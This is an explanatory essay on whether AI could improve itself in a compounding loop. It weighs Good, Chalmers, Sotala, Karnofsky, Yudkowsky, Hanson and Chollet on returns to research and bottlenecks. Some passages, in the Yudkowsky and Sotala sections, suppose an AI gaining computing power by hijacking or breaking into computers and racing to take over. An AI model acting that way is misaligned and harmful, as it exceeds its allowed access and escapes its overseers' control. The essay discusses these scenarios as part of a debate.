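# Could a general AI improve its own design in a compounding loop, and what do comparisons with human minds show?

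## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's gains in ability help produce further gains, either in the same system or in a newly trained successor that it helped design. AI research is mental work, so a machine that can do some of it could help build a better machine, which could then do more of it or do it better. The definition doesn't specify how fast this happens or how much of the work people still do, and most of the argument over the past sixty years has been about those two questions. Some writers expect an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI capability rises far faster than before because AI does the research. Others expect something closer to the ordinary progress of a busy industry.

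### Good's argument and its missing step

The argument from which most later writers start is one paragraph long. Its author was I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
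2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's passage, which Gizmodo printed as "a simple and elegant proof", is simple but lacks a step that a proof would need. If its first three steps are true, they lead to one better machine, perhaps a few. An explosion also requires each round of design to add enough design ability to make the next round possible, and Good's paragraph does not mention this.

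The omission matters because the unstated step can fail even if everything else holds. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better at design than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. If the gain instead stays at 10 per cent, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times better than the first machine.

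In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which he called the "proportionality thesis". As quoted by Cunningham (2026) in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, it holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". The word "always" makes this a strong claim. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues made a similar assumption in passing when they paraphrased Good's claim that machines which had made themselves smarter would spot still further opportunities for improvement. Even if they did, the new opportunities might be smaller than the old ones or harder to exploit. By 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to spread the idea, was treating the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem.

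Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an earlier and more guarded version of the famous argument. He imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which is well short of infinitely fast. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it, and he guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978. He also thought that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. An editor of the volume warned in brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a very long time.

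The name "recursive self-improvement" came later. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined a "seed AI" as one designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think the phrase plausibly began with him. Yudkowsky pictured a program that reads and rewrites its own code, and his glossary discusses which programming language would suit it best. AI did not turn out that way, which affects what "its own design" can mean.

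### How an AI system is made

The present debate centres on large language models. Engineers begin with an architecture, a plan that sets how many layers of arithmetic the model has and how each layer passes its results to the next. They also assemble training data, mostly text and computer code. A training program then gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the real one, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further rounds reward the model for solving problems or for giving answers that people prefer. The final numbers, called weights, hold nearly everything the model has learned, and engineers do not choose any of them individually.

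The model runs inside a scaffold (many authors say "harness"), an ordinary program that supplies tools, memory and instructions, and lets the model act over many steps instead of answering once. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, describes an AI agent as a model and a harness working in an environment. The remaining ingredient is compute, or computing power. Developers use it to train models, to run them, and to do the many smaller experiments that help them decide what to put in the next training run.

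People design a model's architecture, data and training procedure, and training produces its weights. If an AI improved "its own design" today, it would mostly be improving that architecture, data or training procedure. The benefit would appear in the next model trained, while the AI itself stayed the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the human work behind a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. An AI would have to do both to improve its successors without human help.

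One measure of progress on the recipe is algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an explanation from Anthropic in terms of "compute multipliers". With a fourfold multiplier, a developer can use 25 units of compute to train a model that used to need 100, or use 100 units to train one that would have needed 400. One simple measure of these gains is the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

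### What an AI could change

There are several places where an AI could intervene, and they differ enormously in how long one turn of the loop takes. From quick to slow:

- The scaffold. The system rewrites its own instructions, saves a useful procedure to memory or writes itself a new tool. This can take seconds, or hours if it tests the change properly.
- The weights. Further training on the system's own experience alters the model itself. In a method called STaR, which Liu and colleagues describe, a model writes out chains of reasoning, a filter selects among them, and the model then trains on those that survive. A round takes hours to weeks, depending on the size of the model.
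- The training process of a successor. Here the AI proposes a better architecture, better data or a better procedure, tries it at small scale, and leaves the result to a full training run. That takes months.
- The design of chips. A better chip makes all the compute-hungry steps cheaper, but getting from a design to working hardware usually takes more than a year.
- The manufacture of chips. New production machinery and new factories take years, and no amount of thinking makes concrete set at once.

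The generation time is how long one full turn of the loop takes, and the mathematics of the loop depends on it directly. Favaro and Clark think the loop could close sooner than most institutions expect, but they still list the pace of chip fabrication among the things that might hold progress back. Anthropic lists electricity grids as another possible constraint.

A model that criticises its own essay and writes a better draft is not engaged in recursive self-improvement, because it will start its next task no better than before. Liu and colleagues make this kind of revision the lowest of seven stages, which run from refining outputs through changing weights, scaffolds and practice environments up to recursive self-improvement. They also sort the research by the source of the signal that marks a change as good: people, the environment (such as whether code runs), another AI acting as judge,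 or a feedback system that itself changes with experience. A bad signal can be worse than none, since errors accumulate from one round to the next.

Their most useful distinction is between a system that gets better and one that gets better at improving itself. They call the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes the "improver". If a fixed script retrains a coding agent every night on that day's successes, the agent may fix more bugs each week for a year. This improvement is repeated but not recursive, because the script never changes and nothing the agent learns makes the next round of training more productive. It becomes recursive when the gains reach the improver, as they would if the agent took over designing the training script and wrote better scripts as its skill grew. An AI that is good at AI research is a natural candidate for recursive improvement because it is already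 part of the improver. Good test scores in other subjects are much weaker evidence that a system could improve this way.

### Four senses of one phrase

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean some feedback from what AI systems can do to how they get better, but they disagree widely about what else the term requires. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, count the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those for whom any feedback is enough. That definition is too broad, since computers have helped to design computers for decades, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that a technology contributing to its own improvement could describe nearly any technology in human history.

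Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, use "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that no such system exists yet. Clark soon afterwards called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies begins to speed up in a compounding way. Cunningham's collection of definitions includes both, as well as a distinction the forecaster Ajeya Cotra draws between two degrees of full automation. She separates the point at which machines could barely keep the work going without people from the point at which removing the people would make it go faster. A laboratory that had reached only the first point would meet a strict reading of Favaro and Clark's definition but would be slower than the laboratory it replaced.

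Economists tend to care more about whether AI progress speeds up than about who does the work. In their technical work, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed phrase "recursive self-improvement" and speak of self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed. This excludes progress that speeds up because companies buy twice as many chips every year.

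The final idea is growth without limit, which comes from growth models. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, distinguish two cases. In the first, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the second case, which is a much stricter use than Good's. Nobody expects output to become literally infinite, and a model that produces this result has left out whatever would stop the growth.

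None of these senses guarantees the next. AI could do all the research and still discover less each year. Research could also accelerate without full automation, because a fixed number of people could stay involved while the AI's share of the work increased the pace. That acceleration could stop when some input runs short.

People can seem to disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun when they are only using the phrase in different senses. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for some time. He meant that people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. He described the models as having "supportive roles" and did not claim that any model builds its successor unaided.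 In June, Favaro and Clark had written for Anthropic that "we are not there yet", though they reported the same use of models at their own company. All three agree about the facts but apply the phrase to different ones. Neither statement addresses whether the models' help already amounts to self-sustaining acceleration, a question to which Cunningham and colleagues give a tentative "not yet".

Even if people agreed on a definition, they could still disagree about how close companies are to having models make big creative leaps in improving AI systems. Thickstun told the reporters that earlier attempts had brought minor gains and no such leaps. According to Fortune, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to the leaps and finds the prospect frightening.

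### How much each improvement buys

Good's argument is missing a step about returns, which economists describe using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. If one per cent more researchers make 0.6 per cent more discoveries in a year, the elasticity is 0.6, and doubling the staff produces about 50 per cent more discoveries.

That shortfall is the duplication loss, also known as the "stepping-on-toes" effect. Researchers working at the same time unknowingly pursue the same idea or spend time keeping one another informed. The separate harder-ideas effect ("fishing-out") arises because people find the easy discoveries first, so each further one tends to need more effort than the last. Halving the number of researchers would reduce duplication but would not make the remaining ideas easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite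 evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors that steady progress has required ever more research effort.

AI research may be able to offset both drags, since its discoveries can improve the researchers. Progress can keep accelerating on its own only if a one per cent improvement in the algorithms raises the amount of new improvement found each year by more than one per cent, after accounting for both drags. If the increase is exactly one per cent, progress continues at a steady percentage rate. If it is smaller, that rate falls towards zero.

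There are three competing views of the likely outcome. The first is that the loop would compound. Its defenders have long imagined a human researcher who could copy herself, edit her own mind and run many lines of work at once, and inferred from her what a general AI, one with the full range of human mental skills, could do. Sceptics answer that the loop would slow down or look like ordinary technical progress, because new ideas get harder to find, copies get in each other's way, and experiments and chip production take time. The third view is that the outcome depends on the returns to research, which have to be measured and can't be settled by argument alone.

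## The case for a compounding loop: a human researcher who could copy and edit herself

Defenders of a compounding loop imagine a human researcher with some of the powers of a computer program, such as the ability to copy and edit herself. She doesn't have to be a genius. She reads the literature, has reasonable ideas, runs experiments and is often wrong. Much of the comparison's appeal is that nobody has to describe superhuman thinking. If these powers alone would transform her research, an AI that had them would only need to be as good a researcher as she is to get the same result.

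### What each power would change

A child takes two or three decades to become a productive worker, and *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) puts the cost of raising one in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000. The paper compares people with "digital minds", a term that covers both AIs and human minds transferred to computers. A digital mind can copy itself very quickly, and the only cost is the hardware that runs the copy. Copying would therefore let the supply of skilled workers grow quickly. A company that has trained one AI model can run as many copies as it has chips for.

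In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, imagined humans with the same power. His machine, taken from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, copies a person as an adult with the same memories and skills. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, while other copies took up physics or computer science. Karnofsky rated the machine above warp drives and teleporters because minds invent such things.

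The researcher would also gain from thinking faster. In a late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Yudkowsky compared processors that tick two billion times a second with neurons that fire perhaps a hundred times a second. He suspected that a mid-sized cluster of computers, properly programmed, could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. By Sotala's estimate, even a mind that runs only 10 per cent faster gains more than an extra month every year.

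The hardware and the task limit how much of this power software gets, because some steps have to wait for others. Sotala cites Amdahl's law: if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a job, the job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. When they can share 90 per cent of it, a thousand processors make it less than ten times as fast.

Human researchers also tire, change careers and die, and much of what they know is lost when they leave or die. Backups would remove that limit. Sotala describes an idea from the researcher Carl Shulman: save a digital copy of a person while she is rested and keen, and return to it whenever she tires. An AI may not need backups for this purpose, since its designers need not give it boredom or fatigue. But a program's exact state can be saved and restored later, which makes it much less dangerous for an AI to experiment on itself.

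With a backup, she can risk editing her own mind. Someone who wants a better memory today can practise mnemonics, but she can't rewrite the mechanism of memory, and she has only one brain on which to try drugs or surgery. Sotala describes a digital mind that makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, modifies them in different ways, tests them over a long period and deletes the ones that turn out no better. Anyone with a backup can change any number in a program and undo the change, but they may not know which changes would help. Most of the advantages Sotala describes depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, and he allows that improvement could be slow if intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it.

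A scientist with five promising ideas usually has to choose among them. In a follow-up essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Karnofsky described people who live as software and copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful version and make many copies of it. An AI could also be copied, so it could work in parallel like this as soon as it had enough hardware.

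Finally, she could share whatever one copy learns with all the others at once. A human professor can pass on twenty years of experience only by talking, writing and supervising. Sotala suggests that digital minds could package a skill and pass it on whole. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with describing the extreme case in 2004, in which an entire population relies on a few shared skill modules and each mind learns very little for itself. Present AI models can share learning this way only in part. If one copy improves through further training, its owner can replace all the others with it overnight. Two copies that have learned different things can exchange notes, as people can, but combining them into one model takes real work, and writing the first copy's file over the second's would erase what the second had learned.

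Large human groups have trouble working together even when everyone wants the same result, since each member can leave the effort to the rest. Sotala expects copies with one goal and no self-interest to avoid this problem. Yudkowsky doubted that a group was the right comparison. He pointed out that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, although a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. He thought a thousand scientists exchanging words would be no match for one mind that had read all their papers and could connect them directly. If he is right, the comparison with a human researcher understates the case for a compounding loop, because it lets her grow only by adding minds the same size as her own.

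### The argument and its arithmetic

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A competent human researcher can find ways to make AI systems better.
2. She would find them far faster if she could copy herself, think faster, restore earlier versions of herself, edit and test her own mind, pursue many ideas at once and share instantly what any copy learned.
3. Some of her discoveries would make her copies better at research, or let more of them run on the same machines.
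4. Each round of gains would make possible another round at least as large in proportion.
5. A general AI would be at least as good a researcher as she is, and would have these powers because it is software.
6. So a general AI could improve AI systems, itself included, in a compounding loop.

The comparison mainly supports the second premise, which is hard to deny once the researcher's powers are spelled out. It gives very little support to the fourth, the step Good left out, and imagining her powers more vividly doesn't change that. She might do an enormous amount of research and still find that each discovery helped her less with the next.

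A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 researcher-years of labour every calendar year, as much as an institute with a thousand human researchers does in a decade. Progress may not increase as much as labour, since copies can repeat one another's work and thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

Feedback begins when the research changes those numbers. Suppose the copies spend the first year working out how to run on half the computing power. The same machines can then hold 2,000 of them, and they supply 20,000 researcher-years in the second year. If they halve the computing power they need again every year, their labour doubles annually without new chips. If the second halving takes two years and the third takes four, their labour still grows, but its growth rate falls. We can't tell from the list of powers which of these would happen.

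The number of copies is just as uncertain. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked as many computers as the largest criminal networks of the time had, and if each computer were a hundred times as powerful. He assumed that one mind needs ten trillion operations a second. If it needs a hundred times as many, the estimate falls to 120 copies.

### More minds, more ideas

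One way to close the loop is to make many copies, and Karnofsky worked this out with standard models of economic growth. In these models output depends on labour, on capital such as machines, and on productivity, which rises when people have ideas. For most of history extra output fed extra people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Models that include this feedback predict accelerating growth. Over the last few centuries, however, people who grew richer began to have fewer children. Output kept rising but no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. The duplicating machine would restore the link between output and population, because people could spend output on copies.

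Karnofsky's numerical example starts with 100 people who each produce one unit of goods a year. Every ten units pay for one duplicate, and people's ideas in the first year raise productivity by 5 per cent. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, for a total of 115.5, which pays for another 11 or 12 duplicates. Growth is modest at first, but the numbers eventually became too large for his spreadsheet. A version in which the population grew at a steady percentage rate ran for about a thousand simulated years without this problem. Karnofsky thought that the world economy, which now doubles every few decades, could double every year or even every month before it reached physical limits.

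Karnofsky adds in a footnote that more people bring faster progress only if their number grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. His loop therefore also depends on the returns to research, but the requirement is looser. The field as a whole could speed up even as each researcher became less productive, provided the number of researchers grew quickly enough. For AI, this means that computing power has to grow or each copy has to need less of it.

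Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, also expect people to mass-produce minds, though their concern is how strong a moral claim on resources such minds would have. According to a forum post, *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, they reason that AIs take far less time to create than humans, so they would probably come to outnumber us and bring massive economic growth. Shulman and Bostrom add that biological minds are a small part of the space of possible minds. If so, a copied human would be only one of very many possible kinds of digital researcher, and some of the others might suit the work much better.

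### Better minds, better designers

The other way to close the loop is for each generation of minds to be better than the last at designing minds. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the most careful version of this. By "AI" he means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as she is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

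1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he allows much more time than most people who defend the idea. He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning obstacles such as wars, shortages, deliberate prevention and unwillingness to build the next system.

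His argument for the step from AI to AI+ relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He notes that human reproduction isn't extendible, because improving the act doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because once it has produced an AI, researchers can improve the learning algorithm and let it learn for longer. Brain simulation isn't extendible, since a more faithful simulation is no more intelligent than the original. The same limit applies to the imagined researcher. None of her perfect copies is smarter than she is, so anything beyond her level has to come from editing the copies or from the better methods they discover.

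The step from AI+ to AI++ is an argument by induction. Let AI₀ be the human designers and AI₁ the first system more intelligent than they are. Suppose that a system significantly more intelligent than its maker can always build something significantly more intelligent than that maker could have built. Then AI₁ can build AI₂, AI₂ can build AI₃, and so on. If "significantly" means twice as intelligent, seven generations give more than a hundredfold gain.

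This supposition is the "proportionality thesis", the premise missing from Good's version. For Chalmers's argument to work, the thesis has to hold for only one family of designs, and only for enough generations to get far past human level.

Some psychologists and philosophers deny that intelligence is a single thing that can go up or down. Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version needs a capacity G, where more G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. It also needs a capacity H that people care about and that rises if G rises far enough. G could be programming ability, and H could be a kind of scientific reasoning. This version fits AI research better than the original because it allows for an AI with uneven abilities. But Chalmers concedes that nobody knows how many useful abilities would rise along with programming.

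His evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He says that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design, and he compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. But the gap between Turing and an average person isn't "small" on any agreed scale, and Turing also drew on the mathematics and engineering of his time.

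Sotala cites a US presidential advisory council's report that performance on a benchmark production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster machines account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Ideas alone can evidently improve software enormously. But people came up with those ideas, and the planning software got no better at producing them. The figure therefore shows that there was plenty of room for improvement, but not that improvements in software lead to further improvements.

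The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), calls the growth assumptions in Chalmers's paper and in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* scientifically implausible. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process, though he thinks it is more likely to stop because people or machines choose not to continue. He claims only a prima facie case, one that stands until somebody gives a good reason against it.

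Large gains in speed could partly make up for small gains in intelligence. Suppose that computers design their successors, and that each doubling in speed takes two years of design work at the original speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers doesn't expect infinite speed, because physics sets limits, but he thinks a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. The calculation leaves out everything that doesn't speed up with the designers, including the time it takes to build the new computers, as Sotala notes.

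### Changing the part that does the thinking

People have been improving their own thinking for thousands of years, with writing, schools and the scientific method, and no intelligence explosion has followed. Yudkowsky replied that "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry". He traced the causes of any human achievement, such as a bridge, through several levels. Natural selection built the brain, and the brain's circuits do the thinking. People use methods such as science to learn about gravity, and an engineer uses that knowledge to design the bridge. Learning changes the methods and the knowledge but leaves the brain's basic design as evolution made it. He thought people underrate that design because they can't watch their own memory at work.

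An AI could reach the level that humans can't. Yudkowsky imagined asking a capable AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like an ordinary programming job, like writing a chess program, but if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, the AI can install the new one and work on the next problem with a better memory. Sotala adds that the biggest effects would come from improving whatever part of a mind designs new parts. He also describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. A mind with one would see that two differently written programs do the same calculation, as directly as people see that an object is blue in both yellow and red light.

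Yudkowsky explained the effect of this feedback with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An owner who uses it to buy more bonds also earns interest on the interest. Reinvesting changes the equation from *y* = *mt* to d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so growth becomes exponential instead of steady. Yudkowsky didn't believe that anyone could forecast an AI by solving such equations. He used them to explain why he refused to extrapolate from history: "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not".

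He then drew a much bolder conclusion, that a process that feeds on itself should either "flatline" or go "FOOM", by which he meant an AI becoming vastly more capable than anything else within weeks or hours. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 1.0006 more, then after 10,000 rounds there are about 400 times as many as at the start; if it leads to 0.9994, only about one in 400 is left. He knew of programs that had flatlined. A compiler, which translates code into a form that machines can run, might make itself 50 per cent faster by recompiling itself, but only once. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, usefully revised some of its own rules of thumb and then ran out of improvements. He thought that anything between the two outcomes would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he took the history of brain evolution as further evidence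 that returns would not diminish that way.

Mathematically, growth can also fall between fizzling out and exploding. Suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of ability *y*, so that d*y*/d*t* = *m*√*y*. Returns diminish, because a system four times as able improves only twice as fast, but ability still grows without limit, roughly as the square of time. Many other strengths of diminishing returns also give growth that slows in percentage terms but never stops. Yudkowsky's "keyhole" between the two outcomes is therefore wider than he allowed, at least if slow, continued progress counts as passing through it.

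His better point is that a loop can start to behave differently when something outside it changes. He imagined an AI improving so slowly that the changes it had already planned would take fifty years. It then gains much more computing power, by renting machines or breaking into badly defended ones. Even if 10,000 times the hardware made its work only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would benefit from the extra hardware too. He also expected the loop to change once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's main textbook as well as its own code. The AI would then have caught up with the researcher in the human comparison. Hanson replied that tools had long helped to improve other tools, and that no small team had ever taken over the world that way.

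Learning and redesign may be less distinct than Yudkowsky suggested. *AI self-improvement is possible*, a 2023 forum post, argues that growing up is itself a form of self-improvement. Human children learn to walk later than other animals but end up far more capable, which the post attributes to simpler systems in the brain building and training more complex ones. It also describes a player who learns a new game by pretending it is one he already knows, deliberately adapting an old skill. If that is right, the human case shows that a mind can raise its own abilities from a low level to a high one. But each child starts again from genes that earlier generations' learning has not improved, whereas a generation of AI researchers that finds a better training procedure passes it on to the next.

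With present systems, too, the mind being redesigned is usually a successor's, not the AI's own. Yudkowsky thought it possible but less likely that programmers with only partial insight would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI understanding its own workings. He said this would count somewhat against him. His analysis ruled out the same AI then continuing smoothly to the level of a very smart human and a little beyond without an explosion. People still push large language models from each generation to the next, with growing help from the models, and so far that looks more like the path he thought unlikely than the one he expected.

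## The case that self-improvement would slow down or stay ordinary

Sceptics of the compounding loop rarely deny that AI can help to improve AI. Hanson expects growth far faster than today's and denies only that it would come suddenly, from a single project. François Chollet, Thorstad and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accept some kind of loop, at least for the sake of argument, but don't think it would keep speeding up. The writer Eryk Salvaggio doubts that today's systems form a closed loop.

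### One project against everyone else

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that had found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company planned to keep improving them in private until it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could become tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and Hanson saw no sign that its tools had made it radically productive, even at improving tools. He argued that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that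 the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the team failed to take off because its feedback loop was weak, since a mouse doesn't make its inventor any smarter. For him, the important thing was how fast a team's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

Hanson thought that minds, like cities, improve gradually. He believed minds do so mostly by accumulating knowledge, and that clever overall designs add little. One analysis valued the land in and around New York at $28 trillion in 2006, and most of that value comes from how the people there organise themselves. Yet people don't expect a genius to discover the theory of cities and build a rival that makes New York obsolete, because a city works by getting many details right.

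Hanson also appealed to economic history. By his count, the growth rate of the world's overall capacity has jumped only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He attributed all three jumps to better ways of spreading innovations and thought the gains had spread more evenly each time. Yudkowsky called this sort of argument "reference class tennis", since each side can pick the past events that suit it. Three events are a small sample, and Hanson claimed only a weak prior from them.

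They also disagreed about the size of the leap. Hanson estimated that an unimportant AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world within about a week. Yudkowsky rejected that figure and pictured some years of development up to a critical point, then a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before the AI could build molecular machinery. He added that an explosion that took two years would support his argument just as well. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. In a summary in the same book, Sotala puts Hanson's probability for a sudden rise by one hand-coded AI below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky's above 10 per cent.

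*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints fifteen very compressed reasons for Hanson's view. Two of them are that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research and that new architectures were becoming rarer. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites make a much weaker case than his list does, and Muehlhauser agreed. The claims about architecture have held up badly, because a year later researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Hanson's emphasis on knowledge has held up better. Language models owe much of their ability to the enormous quantity of text they absorb, though nobody typed in their knowledge by hand, as the staff did at Cyc, the AI project Hanson admired in 2008.

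Hanson still expects growth to become much faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his prediction that, some time in the next few centuries, the world economy will go through a transition of roughly a decade and then double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. But he doubts that one project could keep the gains to itself. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he objected that Bostrom's picture of an AI overtaking all of humanity seems to assume a project that shares nothing while everybody else's tools stop improving. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) presents his later argument that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project long keeps secret are each quite rare. A commenter pointed out that the first two may go together, since an AI able to improve itself could produce both at once. If so,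 all three are more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent.

Recent evidence for his argument is mixed. Leading models have come from large companies with huge computing budgets, not from a basement. But his argument also depends on innovations leaking, and the companies try to prevent that. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic removed from a METR report the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques.

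### Civilisation as the thing that improves

Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used programming library for neural networks, published his essay against the intelligence explosion in November 2017. Its title originally included the word "impossibility", but his website now lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered it line by line in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

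The weakest part of Chollet's essay is its claim that general intelligence doesn't exist. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. But most of those problems have no pattern, and the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) on the next toss, which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule works for a coin with any bias, while one that always predicts 73 per cent suits only one bias. Neither can predict pure noise, but Laplace's rule is still more general in any world with biased coins, and AI needs to be general only in this sense.

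Chollet also argued that a mind can't get far beyond its surroundings. He noted that children who grow up outside human culture don't acquire language, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read. People with extremely high IQs, he added, don't take over the world or even solve most of the great problems they work on. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so we can learn little from the differences between them about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. He argued that it would have been a mistake to infer that humans couldn't build a rocket because even the cleverest chimpanzee never has.

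His favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. In three days it surpassed everything that people had learned about Go. This refutes the idea that a machine always needs an inherited culture. But Go has exact rules, and a program can compute who won almost instantly. An AI researcher has to run an experiment to test each idea, and sometimes can't tell whether the experiment measured the right thing.

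Chollet's strongest argument is that no single mind, human or artificial, could design its superior alone. No human being has ever built an intelligence greater than their own. If one is ever built, he argued, it will be the work of civilisation, meaning billions of brains over thousands of years with the help of books, mathematics and computers. A future AI would be one more contributor to that work. Chollet accepts that there is a self-improvement loop, but thinks it has been running for a very long time with steady results. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, despite exponentially growing investment in science.

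He attributed the steadiness to bottlenecks. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that tweaking one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky argued that one mind can sometimes outdo a crowd. In "Kasparov versus the World", the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky also imagined speeding up the brains of AI researchers a thousandfold while leaving their computers unchanged. He guessed that progress might then be only 50 times as fast, but surely would not stay at its old speed. An AI also need not be in the position of a single person if it can be copied.

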